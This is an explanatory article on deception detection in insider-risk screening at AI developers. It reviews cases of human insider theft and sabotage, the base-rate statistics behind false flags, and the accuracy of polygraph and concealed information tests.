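# Deception detection in insider-risk screening at AI developers

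## What a screening programme at an AI developer has to find

Insider-risk screening examines employees and applicants for signs that they might steal from their organisation or damage it. Governments have long screened people who handle secrets. Companies that build advanced AI now face a similar problem, because some of their staff can reach files that a competitor or a foreign state would pay a great deal for. Screening methods include the polygraph (an instrument that records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions), structured interviews, checklists of warning signs, and software that tracks what staff do on company systems. Several of these are forms of deception detection, which means trying to tell from a person's body, words or conduct whether they are lying or hiding something.

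An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information, including contractors and interns as well as permanent employees. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm, whether on purpose, under pressure or by mistake. Deception detection is of little use against mistakes, because someone who is careless with a password has nothing to hide.

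The two kinds of deliberate harm that AI developers worry about most are theft of model weights and sabotage. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Sabotage can target models, data, code, research or safety work. It can be hard to tell that sabotage has happened, because a corrupted experiment may look like an ordinary failed one.

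Screening means testing many people when there is no known incident or suspect, whereas a specific-incident investigation means questioning a limited set of people about a known event. An investigator can ask whether someone entered a certain room on a certain evening, but a screener has to ask something like "have you ever mishandled confidential information?", and many honest people will feel uneasy about their answer.

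### Four targets of detection

Someone designing a screen has to decide which of four things the questions are after.

Lie detection has its best chance with false statements about the past. If an applicant claims to have left a previous job by choice when the employer dismissed him for copying files, he knows the truth and is lying. Lie detection is also least needed for such statements, because a former employer or a court record can often settle the matter. It works badly when people do not see what they did as wrong or have half forgotten it.

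A concealed tie is a relationship that exists at the time of the test and that the person keeps from the employer, such as a second job, a stake in a rival firm or a contact in an intelligence service. The person usually knows about the tie, but a "recruiter" or "investor" may be secretly working for a government, and a test for lying cannot reveal what the person being tested does not know. A tie that someone declares openly is not deception either, even if it worries the employer.

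A present intention is a plan to steal or sabotage that the person already holds. Only that person has direct access to it, and the plan can be tentative. An engineer who has wondered about taking notes to the next job may sincerely say that there is no plan. Researchers also have trouble scoring a test of intention, because someone who meant harm and then dropped the idea leaves the same evidence as someone who never meant any.

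A screening test cannot detect an intention that the applicant has not yet formed. An applicant may truthfully say that he means no harm, then form a harmful intention after a rival approaches him two years later or he falls out with a manager. Even a lie detector that never made an error would pass him, because he is not lying when he takes the test. Repeating the test helps only if a session falls between his forming the intention and acting on it, or if a later session reveals what he has done.

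Employers can try to forecast an applicant's future conduct. An applicant who admits to an earlier theft is a worse prospect than one with a clean history, and lie detection might help to produce the admission. Even if the admission is true, a forecast based on it can be wrong.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best documented case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said his thefts began three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

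The Wire China assembled a timeline of those three years from trial evidence. In August 2020, fifteen months after starting at Google, Ding began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies over 2021 and early 2022, with little result. In May 2022 Ding took a call from the chairman of a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer. On 21 May he uploaded a first batch of 129 files to a personal Google account.

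Ding pasted text from Google's internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. This got the material past Google's data-loss software, according to the indictment, which prosecutors summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A member of Google's security team explained at the trial that the pasting stripped out the authors' names and folder locations that the software relied on. By the time the uploads stopped in spring 2023, Ding had moved 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to the government's count in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

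Prosecutors identified 105 trade secrets on roughly 2,400 of the pages Ding took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they concerned Google's specialised AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. That description does not include model weights. Prosecutors also offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone.

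Google questioned Ding once while he still worked there. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, and on 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed him by video. Ding had already founded his own company and had pitched it to investors in Beijing two weeks earlier, but he told Fuller that he had no other job and was not looking for one. He then signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices, and Fuller closed the case.

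During that call Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning. His intern was swiping his badge at Google's offices from time to time so that he would appear to be at work. The Wire China pointed out that Google could have caught the discrepancy by comparing the locations of his laptop and badge. In the only interview on record, the interviewer had a specific concern but accepted a false answer that the company's own data could have contradicted at the time. This was a single routine interview, not a formal credibility test, so it is weak evidence about interviews in general. It does show that an interviewer who doesn't check answers against records can miss a lie that those records could expose.

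In late December 2023, someone outside Google alerted the company to Ding's presentation in Beijing, and it suspended his access within about an hour. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and FBI agents searched his home the day before.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, the more serious offence of stealing them to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he left the theft convictions in place, Reuters reported. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced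 to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A test in 2019 may have had nothing to find, since the published trial evidence doesn't point to a false statement, a hidden tie or a plan when Google hired the engineer. A screener who questioned him again in 2021 might have learned that he was talking to a recruiter, which is ordinary for an engineer. He had no concealed tie that an employer would want to know about until about June 2022, when the start-up offered him the post, and by then the copying had begun.

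The espionage counts also illustrate how hard it is to establish an intention. Courthouse News reported that, at a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria told prosecutors he could not readily infer what Ding intended in April 2023 from what Ding did that September or October. Criminal courts demand more certainty than an employer does, and these counts depended on one narrow intention, to benefit a foreign state. But the prosecutors had private messages, business plans and computer logs covering several years, which is much more evidence than a screener can get from an hour of prepared questions.

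The way Ding seems to have thought about the material also makes screening harder. In August 2022 his new business partner asked whether an internal Google library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. His lawyers later described the files as personal notes. Someone who reasons this way could deny ever having stolen from an employer and feel that the denial was more or less true.

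### The recording device at OpenAI

In the second case, a former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to a single count of secretly recording private conversations and faces trial on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. He joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage.

The FBI claims that from 24 September 2026 he used his spouse's chatbot account to ask about building, installing and encrypting audio recorders. He also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and the whereabouts of executives. He allegedly hid a thumb-sized circuit board and microphone behind a television in an executive conference room on or about 28 September, a date the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's counter-surveillance team found the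 device in a sweep on 30 September. The FBI alleges that a camera filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. OpenAI dismissed him on 9 October, and agents arrested him the same day.

Forlini (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that, as of mid-October, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked. OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, the recording device put at risk what people said in a room about research results, product plans and dealings with governments.

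Whether a test at hiring could have found anything depends on when an alleged tie began. Prosecutors say he was in frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, and that this person was recruiting him for a job on a Saudi AI project. The dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a blog post relaying WIRED, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, the contact may have overlapped with his hiring, and an interviewer who asked about foreign officials might have heard of it.

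It is much less clear that this would have mattered. Talking to someone about a job is legal, and he might have disclosed it. The defence argued in November that prosecutors had conceded finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the defence had no basis for treating the investigation as over. 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), relaying CNBC, reports both positions. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge granted bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that the engineer was spying for the Saudi government.

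The alleged preparations began fourteen months after he joined. By the prosecution's dates, the first chatbot queries came about four days before the device was planted. A test given once a year on a random day would have had roughly a one in ninety chance of falling within those four days. He may have formed the intention before he made the queries, which would raise that chance, but nobody has published evidence of that.

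### Disrupted training at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of sabotage in 2024. It alleged that he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and that in June and July he wrote and altered code to disrupt the training of a research project's models. ByteDance dismissed him in August, confirmed the dismissal publicly in October and sued him in November for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

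The size of the damage is in dispute. According to posts on Chinese social media, it ran to tens of millions of dollars and affected thousands of chips. ByteDance called such figures greatly exaggerated and said that its commercial products had not suffered. Its public statements gave little detail on how it traced the trouble to him, which is what anyone designing a defence against sabotage would most like to know.

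If ByteDance is right about the motive, a test at intake would not have detected it, because he could not have had a grievance over the team's resources before he joined the team. He was also an intern, so a programme built around permanent staff could easily have left him out.

### What known cases leave out

No one has reported stolen model weights in any of the three cases, which complicates the choice of whom to screen. A hypothetical company might have 5,000 staff, 500 of whom can access model weights. Screening only those 500 would focus effort where a single theft could do the most harm. It could also miss an engineer who copies chip designs or someone who puts a recorder in a meeting room. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he took, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI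 Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Screening all 5,000 would cover staff without access to the weights, but it would require ten times as many tests and put many more innocent staff at risk of a false accusation.

The cases are also a biased sample because they exclude insiders who were never detected. Ding, for example, advertised his Google experience on a stage in Beijing. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour, though less blatantly. Chhabria's August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. An insider who copies one set of files, tells nobody and stays in the job for another three years does not appear in court reports. Companies may also prefer to let a suspect leave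 quietly, which keeps the case out of court.

This bias makes the three cases weaker evidence that testing at hiring is pointless. In all three, the person seems to have formed the intention on the job, though in two of them we have only an accuser's word for it. An agent whom a foreign service had placed in the company from the start would already have a concealed tie and an intention to act at the interview, and would probably take more trouble than Ding did to stay hidden. Such agents may be very rare, but published cases cannot show how rare.

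To judge a screening method, a company needs three quantities. The base rate is the share of the tested group who are offenders. Sensitivity is the share of offenders whom the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags. Together they determine what share of flagged people are guilty, but the known cases at AI developers provide none of them. Nobody knows how many offenders went unnoticed, so the base rate is a guess. Measuring sensitivity requires testing people whose guilt has been established by other means, and there are hardly any. Measuring the false-positive rate requires a group of staff whose innocence is certain.

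Martin and Mercer pointed out in 2025 that evidence is thin across personnel security, the measures organisations use to try to reduce insider risk. An AI developer choosing a method today has to use figures from elsewhere, mostly from laboratory experiments with mock crimes and from government programmes, where the people tested, the stakes and the share of real offenders may all differ from its own.

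## How to estimate true and false flags before choosing a test

Before buying a test or hiring an examiner, a company can estimate how many people the test will flag and how many of them will be innocent. It has to assume the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, but trying different values quickly shows which assumptions matter most.

### Bayes' theorem

A test's positive predictive value is the probability that a person it flags is an offender. It is easily confused with sensitivity, which is the share of offenders the test flags. If a test flags 80 percent of offenders, a flagged person may still be far less than 80 percent likely to be guilty, because the test also flags some innocent people, who may vastly outnumber offenders. Statisticians call ignoring this imbalance the base-rate fallacy. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel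 Surveillance* (2025) argues that European Union judges and legislators struggle to take the imbalance into account when they deal with mass surveillance.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, avoids the mistake. Take the share of the whole group who are offenders and draw a flag, and divide it by the share of the whole group who draw a flag for any reason. With b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate:

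Positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Bayes' theorem is easier to apply mentally using odds. A flag multiplies the odds of guilt by s/f, the share of offenders flagged divided by the share of innocent people flagged. If a test flags 80 percent of offenders and 16 percent of innocent people, a flag multiplies the odds by five. That is fairly strong evidence, enough to turn even odds into 5 to 1. But if only one person in 1,000 is an offender, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 5 to 999, or only about one chance in 200.

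The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which the US Department of Energy commissioned, expresses the same result as a "false positive index". This is the number of innocent people flagged for each offender caught. The positive predictive value equals 1 divided by (1 + the index), so an index of 4 means one flagged person in five is guilty.

### Accuracy and the decision threshold

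Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, which is the lowest score that counts as a flag. Offenders tend to score higher than innocent people, but the two groups' scores overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more offenders and also flags more innocent people.

You can describe a test without choosing a threshold by plotting its sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, called the accuracy index, is the chance that a randomly chosen offender scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent person. An index of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect.

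The National Research Council gives three possible thresholds for a test with an index of 0.80, and a seller could quote the figures for any of them. A "suspicious" threshold catches 88 percent of deceptive people but also flags half of the truthful ones. A "friendly" threshold flags only 12 percent of truthful people but catches just half of the deceptive ones. A balanced threshold between these two classifies 72.5 percent of each group correctly.

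Examiners may also apply different thresholds without realising it. In a 1981 experiment that the Council describes, Szucko and Kleinmuntz had six experienced interpreters read polygraph charts from 15 guilty and 15 innocent participants in a mock crime. The interpreters rated their confidence in each person's guilt on an eight-category scale. With the cut-off at the same point on that scale, the most cautious interpreter would have flagged 27 percent of the innocent participants and the least cautious 76 percent. A company that hires several examiners may therefore get different rates of true and false flags from each one.

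### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's best-known example is a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the Council expected of polygraphs in real screening. The table gives the Council's results at three thresholds, with the last column calculated from them.

| Sensitivity | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
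|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 340 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

Moving the threshold can only trade false flags against missed spies. At the suspicious setting, investigators would have to find 8 spies among 1,606 flagged people. At the friendly setting, they would have only 41 people to investigate, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass the test.

The percentage of correct results is a misleading measure of the friendly setting. That setting classifies 99.5 percent of the workforce correctly, against 84 percent for the suspicious one, but declaring everyone innocent without testing anyone would be correct for 99.9 percent.

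Other single-number scores can also mislead. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic company data, compared language models as detectors of insider threats. Two models had the same F1 score of 0.80 for their final verdicts (F1 combines the share of offenders found with the share of accusations that are right). Yet their baseline false-positive rates were 2.1 and 81.3 percent, and they escalated 3 and 41 people respectively. A buyer should ask for the sensitivity and the false-positive rate at the threshold the company would use.

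Passing the test is weak evidence of innocence too. In the 10,000-person example, an employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test. After a pass, that chance falls to about 1 in 4,200 at the suspicious setting and about 1 in 1,250 at the friendly one. But the National Research Council found that US polygraph and counterintelligence officials widely believed that passing "cleared" a person.

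When a programme flags very few people, a company can also use the share flagged to estimate what share of offenders it catches. If offenders are rare, nearly all flags are false, so the share of people flagged is close to the false-positive rate. The Council made this estimate for the US Department of Defense, which had reported that 290 of 8,784 polygraph examinations, or about 3 percent, produced significant responses or substantive information. A test that flags 3 percent of people would catch 48 percent of serious violators if its accuracy index were 0.90, 25 percent at 0.80 and 14 percent at 0.70.

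### Why the base rate matters more than accuracy

A test that is useful in one group can be nearly useless in another where far fewer people are guilty. For example, a test might have an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the guilty people. If half of the people tested are guilty, as may happen when police already have suspects, 81 percent of those flagged are guilty. If one in 1,000 is guilty, 0.4 percent of those flagged are guilty, according to the National Research Council. Among 10,000 people, the test would produce 2,500 correct flags and about 575 false ones in the first case, and 5 correct flags and about 1,160 false ones in the second.

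Testing a group with a higher share of offenders can reduce false flags more than improving the test's accuracy. For a group with one offender per 1,000 people and a sensitivity of 80 percent, the National Research Council calculated a false positive index (the number of false flags per offender correctly flagged) of 741 for a poor test with an accuracy index of 0.60, and 208 for a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. That improvement in accuracy would be enormous by the standards of lie detection, but it reduces the false positive index by a factor of less than four. Using the more accurate test on a group with one offender per 100 people reduces the index tenfold, from 208 to 21.

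These figures assume that the scores of deceptive and truthful people form two bell curves of equal width. The Council chose that model for convenience and warned against taking the exact numbers literally, but it expected any credible alternative model to give numbers of the same order of magnitude.

### The example company

Suppose that the example company has 5 malicious insiders among its 5,000 staff, and that its test has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 16 percent. These two rates are generous, since they match those of the Council's hypothetical test with an accuracy index of 0.90.

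The test catches 4 of the 5 insiders. It also flags 16 percent of the other 4,995 people, which is about 799. Of the 803 people flagged, 0.5 percent are guilty. If it takes 40 hours to investigate and clear each innocent person, the company spends about 32,000 hours on false flags, or a year's work for around 18 full-time investigators.

The number of false flags depends very little on whether the company has 1 malicious insider or 50. With 1 instead of 5, the test would still flag about 800 innocent people, and with 50 it would flag 792. The company can therefore forecast the number of false flags quite well even if it has little idea whether the test will catch one person or forty. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, about one employee in six would have to be a malicious insider. Alternatively, at the assumed base rate, the test would have to flag only 0.08 percent of innocent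 people, a rate 200 times lower.

Now suppose the company tests only the 500 people who can reach model weights, and one in 100 of them is a malicious insider. The test again catches 4 of the 5 insiders, but it flags only about 79 innocent people. The predictive value rises to 4.8 percent, and the hours fall to about 3,200.

The second calculation puts all 5 insiders in the smaller group, which may be wrong. A foreign service would probably prefer to recruit someone with access to the weights, so some concentration there is plausible. However, Linwei Ding's thefts from Google concerned chips and networking. If insiders were spread evenly over the workforce, the group of 500 would contain 0.5 insiders on average, and the predictive value would stay at 0.5 percent.

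Governments have narrowed their testing in this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department reduced the number of employees subject to testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false flags roughly in proportion, but it does not by itself lower the chance that an honest employee who is still tested will be flagged. The National Research Council made this objection to a commission on FBI security, which had claimed that testing only the highest-risk staff would minimise the risk of false positives.

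### Second tests and yearly tests

A company might give a second test to everyone who fails the first, and investigate only those who fail both. If the two tests make errors independently, the National Research Council's rule is to multiply their rates. Two tests like the one above would have a combined sensitivity of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and a combined false-positive rate of 0.16 × 0.16, or 2.56 percent. The figures below are for the example company and rest on the same assumptions. The hours exclude the time spent giving the tests.

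| Who takes the tests | Tests a person must fail | Insiders caught | Innocent people flagged | Predictive value | Hours on innocent flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff, 5 insiders | One | 4 | 799 | 0.5% | 32,000 |
| 5,000 staff, 5 insiders | Two, independent | 3.2 | 128 | 2.4% | 5,100 |
| 500 staff, 5 insiders | One | 4 | 79 | 4.8% | 3,200 |
| 500 staff, 5 insiders | Two, independent | 3.2 | 13 | 20% | 500 |

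The second test removes 84 percent of the false flags but also misses another 0.8 insiders on average. A person in the full workforce who fails both tests is still almost certainly innocent. Guilt becomes more likely than not only after five independent failures in a row, and a real insider has only a 33 percent chance of failing all five.

The company could instead investigate anyone who fails either test. If everyone took both tests, it would catch 4.8 of its 5 insiders on average and flag about 1,470 innocent people.

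Doctors often follow a cheap scan with a more accurate biopsy. The National Research Council found no comparable follow-up test for the polygraph, so checking a polygraph flag required a detailed investigation.

False flags accumulate under yearly testing as they do under a rule that counts any failure. An honest employee has an 84 percent chance of passing one test. The chance of passing five yearly tests is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 percent, so 58 percent of honest staff would be flagged at least once. In a workforce of 5,000, that is about 2,900 people. Someone who was a malicious insider throughout the five years would almost certainly fail at least once, but someone who formed the intention in the fifth year would face only one relevant test.

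The figures of 128 people and 58 percent hold only if a person's errors are independent, meaning that an innocent person who fails once is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail again. That is doubtful when the cause of the first failure remains. For example, some people are anxious whenever anyone questions their honesty, and others feel guilty about something trivial. The Council also cites evidence suggesting that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react the way deceptive people are expected to.

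In the extreme case, the same 799 innocent people fail every time. A second test then clears none of them, and the predictive value stays at 0.5 percent. Five yearly tests flag 16 percent of honest staff instead of 58 percent, but the company suspects the same people every year. If an innocent person who failed once had an even chance of failing again, the second test would leave about 400 false flags. Misses can also repeat, because an insider who has learned to beat the test may beat it each time.

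There is very little evidence on how often errors repeat. For a 2000 paper in the American Polygraph Association's journal, William Yankee and Douglas Grimsley gave 72 students the same polygraph test on consecutive days. Half of the students had taken part in a mock theft of a watch. On the first day, the examiner made 3 wrong decisions and got 21 inconclusive results. On the second day, there were 6 wrong decisions and 22 inconclusive results. None of the innocent students failed on the first day, so the study couldn't show how often false accusations repeat. Yankee and Grimsley noted a "dearth" of such studies.

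The calculations above assume that everyone either passes or fails, so they leave out inconclusive results. If 29 percent of the example company's staff had inconclusive tests, as on the students' first day, the company would have to decide how to handle about 1,450 people.

A second test is more likely to help if its errors have different causes from the first test's errors. Repeating a stressful interview may upset the same people again, but checking their answers against travel or badge records should not depend on how nervous they are.

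Correlated errors matter just as much for software that counts warning signs. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system with 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, but a system that flags anyone who matches at least 15 would flag about 226 innocent people in a million.

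That would mean roughly one false flag among the example company's 5,000 staff. If the company lowered the threshold to any 10 indicators, the same formula would give about 159, and software that repeats the check every day has many more chances to produce false flags. Pollanen found that correlations between indicators make such systems even more fragile. For example, a parent who starts working at night may trigger the indicators for late logins, remote access and unusual downloads at once, and the system would count this one change as three suspicious facts.

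### How rare malicious insiders are

The National Research Council wrote that true base rates "are never known for any type of screening situation" and could offer only rough bounds. It counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Even if the true number of spies were ten times as high, the rate would be one in 10,000. The Council concluded that the rate of major threats in US security agencies was almost certainly far below 1 percent.

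Records of known government cases are incomplete in the same way as those from AI developers. Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) expanded a US defence research project on espionage to cover the deliberate, unauthorised removal of any Defense Department resources. They included only publicly known cases, so their collection can establish only the minimum number that occurred.

It is sensible to try several base rates. With the example company's test, one insider in 10,000 gives a predictive value of 0.05 percent, one in 1,000 gives 0.5 percent, and one in 100 gives 4.8 percent. A flagged person is very probably innocent throughout this hundredfold range of base rates, so a company doesn't need a better estimate to see that it shouldn't dismiss people on the basis of a flag alone.

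Minor violations are much more common than espionage, which requires a motive, usually a recipient, and a willingness to risk prison. Staff can commit a minor violation any day, through carelessness or because a rule gets in the way of their work. Officials repeatedly told the National Research Council that almost everyone who had held a security clearance had committed at least one minor infraction.

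A vague question can therefore make a test look much better than it is. Suppose that 90 percent of the example company's staff have broken a confidentiality rule, perhaps by describing a project to a spouse. If the test again flagged 80 percent of the people who had done what it asked about and 16 percent of those who had not, it would flag 3,600 people correctly and 80 wrongly. Its predictive value would be 98 percent, but the company would have learned almost nothing about who might steal its models.

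Among the first 2,000 people in the US Department of Energy's polygraph screening programme, 85 showed significant responses, and the department cleared all of them after they admitted minor infractions. If the programme was looking for spies, as officials told the Council, and none of the 85 was hiding something worse, all 85 results were false positives. If it was looking for any infraction, it had probably missed many among the people who passed. Some of the department's representatives nevertheless took the admissions as proof of high accuracy.

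## How polygraph tests work and how accurate they are

The calculations for the example company assumed values for a test's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Researchers have tried for decades to measure both for the polygraph and still disagree. Nearly all their studies concern questioning about one known event, such as a theft, rather than screening.

### What happens in a session

Most of a polygraph session is conversation. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a recorded debate from a British centre for security research, Don Grubin says the interview before the test can take a couple of hours or more. Grubin is a forensic psychiatrist who helped set up polygraph testing of sex offenders in Britain. The examiner uses the interview to build rapport, focus the person on the coming questions and assure them that truthful people pass.

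The examiner then attaches the sensors. At Sberbank, a Russian bank that screens job applicants and staff in sensitive roles, the sensors record breathing at the chest and abdomen, heart activity, tremor and sweating, which changes how well the skin conducts electricity. The person answers only yes or no. The bank's researchers describe the procedure in *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* (Asonov, Krylov and colleagues, 2023).

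A typical test about a single event has three questions about the event and three comparison questions. The examiner usually goes through the list three times, because a single reaction could come from a cough or a stray thought.

The examiner scores the charts by comparing the reactions to the two kinds of question, giving each comparison a number and adding up the numbers. The total determines whether the result is truthful, deceptive or inconclusive. Software can also score the charts. *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* describes how such programs remove the traces of movement and deep breaths, measure the remaining reactions and enter the measurements into a statistical model.

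If the charts suggest deception, the examiner usually asks the person to explain the reactions, and the conversation can turn into an interrogation. Some people then confess. Researchers later use those confessions to judge whether the test was right, and this practice is the source of the longest-running argument about polygraph accuracy.

### The comparison question test

The comparison question test is the most common polygraph test in the world. Suppose someone has copied model weights and the company questions an engineer about it. A relevant question would be "Did you copy those weights?" A guilty engineer may react strongly to it, but so may an innocent one whose career depends on the answer. The examiner therefore needs something to compare the reaction with.

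A comparison question might be "Have you ever taken something that didn't belong to you?" Almost everyone has, but during the first interview the examiner gives the impression that admitting it would look bad, so the engineer says no and is either lying or unsure. An innocent engineer should then worry more about this question than about the question about the weights, while a guilty engineer should worry more about the weights question because it is the more immediate threat. In another version, the "directed lie" test, the examiner tells the person to lie in answer to a harmless question, such as whether they have ever broken a traffic law.

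The test therefore measures which question matters more to the person, and lying is only one reason a question might matter. No bodily reaction is unique to lying. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, called this the main obstacle to detecting deception directly, because "Did you do it?" may strongly arouse both honest and deceptive suspects. An innocent engineer who fears a false accusation more than an awkward question about petty theft will produce the same kind of chart as a guilty one.

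Supporters answer that a test can work before anyone fully understands why. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, compare the test to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades without fully knowing how it worked. They point out that the test distinguishes liars from truth-tellers fairly well even in experiments where nothing is at stake, so fear can't be the only reason it works. They favour theories based on attention and mental effort but concede that researchers have hardly tested them.

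Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who debated Grubin for CREST, prefers to compare the polygraph to an airport scanner, arguing that nobody would fly if the operators didn't know which dangerous materials it missed. His comparison is more relevant to screening, because an employer would need a theory of why a test worked on mock thefts to know whether to expect the same from a question about foreign contacts.

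### The concealed information test

The concealed information test avoids the problem by testing for recognition rather than lying. Suppose a thief stole a laptop and carried it away in a gym bag, and only the thief and the investigators know about the bag. The examiner asks what the thief used to carry the laptop and reads out six possibilities, including a gym bag, a cardboard box and a suitcase. People react more strongly to an item that means something to them, so the thief should react most to the gym bag. An innocent person has no reason to react to it more than to any other item.

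The examiner can reduce the risk of a false accusation by asking more questions. An innocent person has a one in six chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer on one question. The chance of doing so on every question is one in 36 with two questions and one in 1,296 with four.

Laboratory results are good. Ben-Shakhar reports a 2003 meta-analysis, which he published with Eitan Elaad, that pooled 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants and used only the skin reaction. The average effect size was 1.55, meaning that the average scores of people with and without the hidden knowledge were 1.55 standard deviations apart. For mock crimes, it was 2.1. If the scores formed bell curves of equal width, these effect sizes would correspond to accuracy indices of about 0.86 and 0.93. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites the same meta-analysis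 for an average sensitivity of 83 percent and a false-positive rate of 4 percent.

The test has done worse in real cases. In two studies of Israeli police investigations, it wrongly flagged only 2 and 5 percent of innocent people but missed 42 and 20 percent of the guilty. The police asked about two questions per case on average, far fewer than experts recommend, and gave the test right after a comparison question test, which may have dulled people's reactions. The misses may therefore be due more to how the police used the test than to its limits.

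Innocent people can also recognise details of an incident. News reports revealed where the recorder at OpenAI was allegedly hidden, so any colleague who read them would recognise the answer. An engineer who works with a stolen file every day will react to its name, as will the employee who reported the theft. An AI developer that wants to keep this test available has to record a few details of an incident early and keep them from everyone it may later question.

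The concealed information test cannot be used for general screening, because without a known event the examiner has no right answer to place among the wrong ones. A "searching" version partly relaxes this requirement. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) told some of their 81 participants where an imaginary terrorist attack would take place and moved a dot across a map. Informed participants' breathing and skin reactions changed as the dot passed the target. An investigator could in principle find an unknown location this way, but would still have to know that there was a plot and roughly where to look.

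### Accuracy in the main reviews

The National Research Council reviewed 194 polygraph studies for its 2003 report and found that only 57 met minimal scientific standards and had usable numbers. The laboratory data came from 3,099 tests on 52 groups of participants, mostly students, military trainees and other volunteers. Seven sets of field data, drawn from police and examiners' files, added 582 tests.

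The National Research Council calculated a median accuracy index of 0.86 for the laboratory data and 0.89 for the field data. Within the laboratory data, the median was 0.85 for comparison question tests and 0.88 for concealed information tests. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Results varied widely between studies. At thresholds that falsely flagged about 10 percent of truthful people, the share of deceptive people correctly flagged ranged from 43 to 100 percent.

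Gougler, Nelson and colleagues (2011) pooled 45 samples with 3,723 examinations in *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Validated Techniques*, a survey published by the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body. After excluding two studies as outliers, they reported an accuracy of 0.89 for tests about a single issue and 0.85 for tests covering several separate issues. About 11 percent of single-issue tests and 12.5 percent of multiple-issue tests were inconclusive. If the accuracy figures count only conclusive results, as is usual in this literature, then about 79 and 74 percent of all tests, respectively, gave a correct verdict.

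The largest review, by Honts and colleagues, covers 138 datasets and 11,053 decisions on comparison question tests. Their main figure, 0.69, is a correlation between the truth and the test result, not the share of results that were correct. They counted inconclusive results as halfway between right and wrong. If there were as many guilty people as innocent people, errors were equally common in both groups and no test was inconclusive, this correlation would mean that about 85 percent of results were correct.

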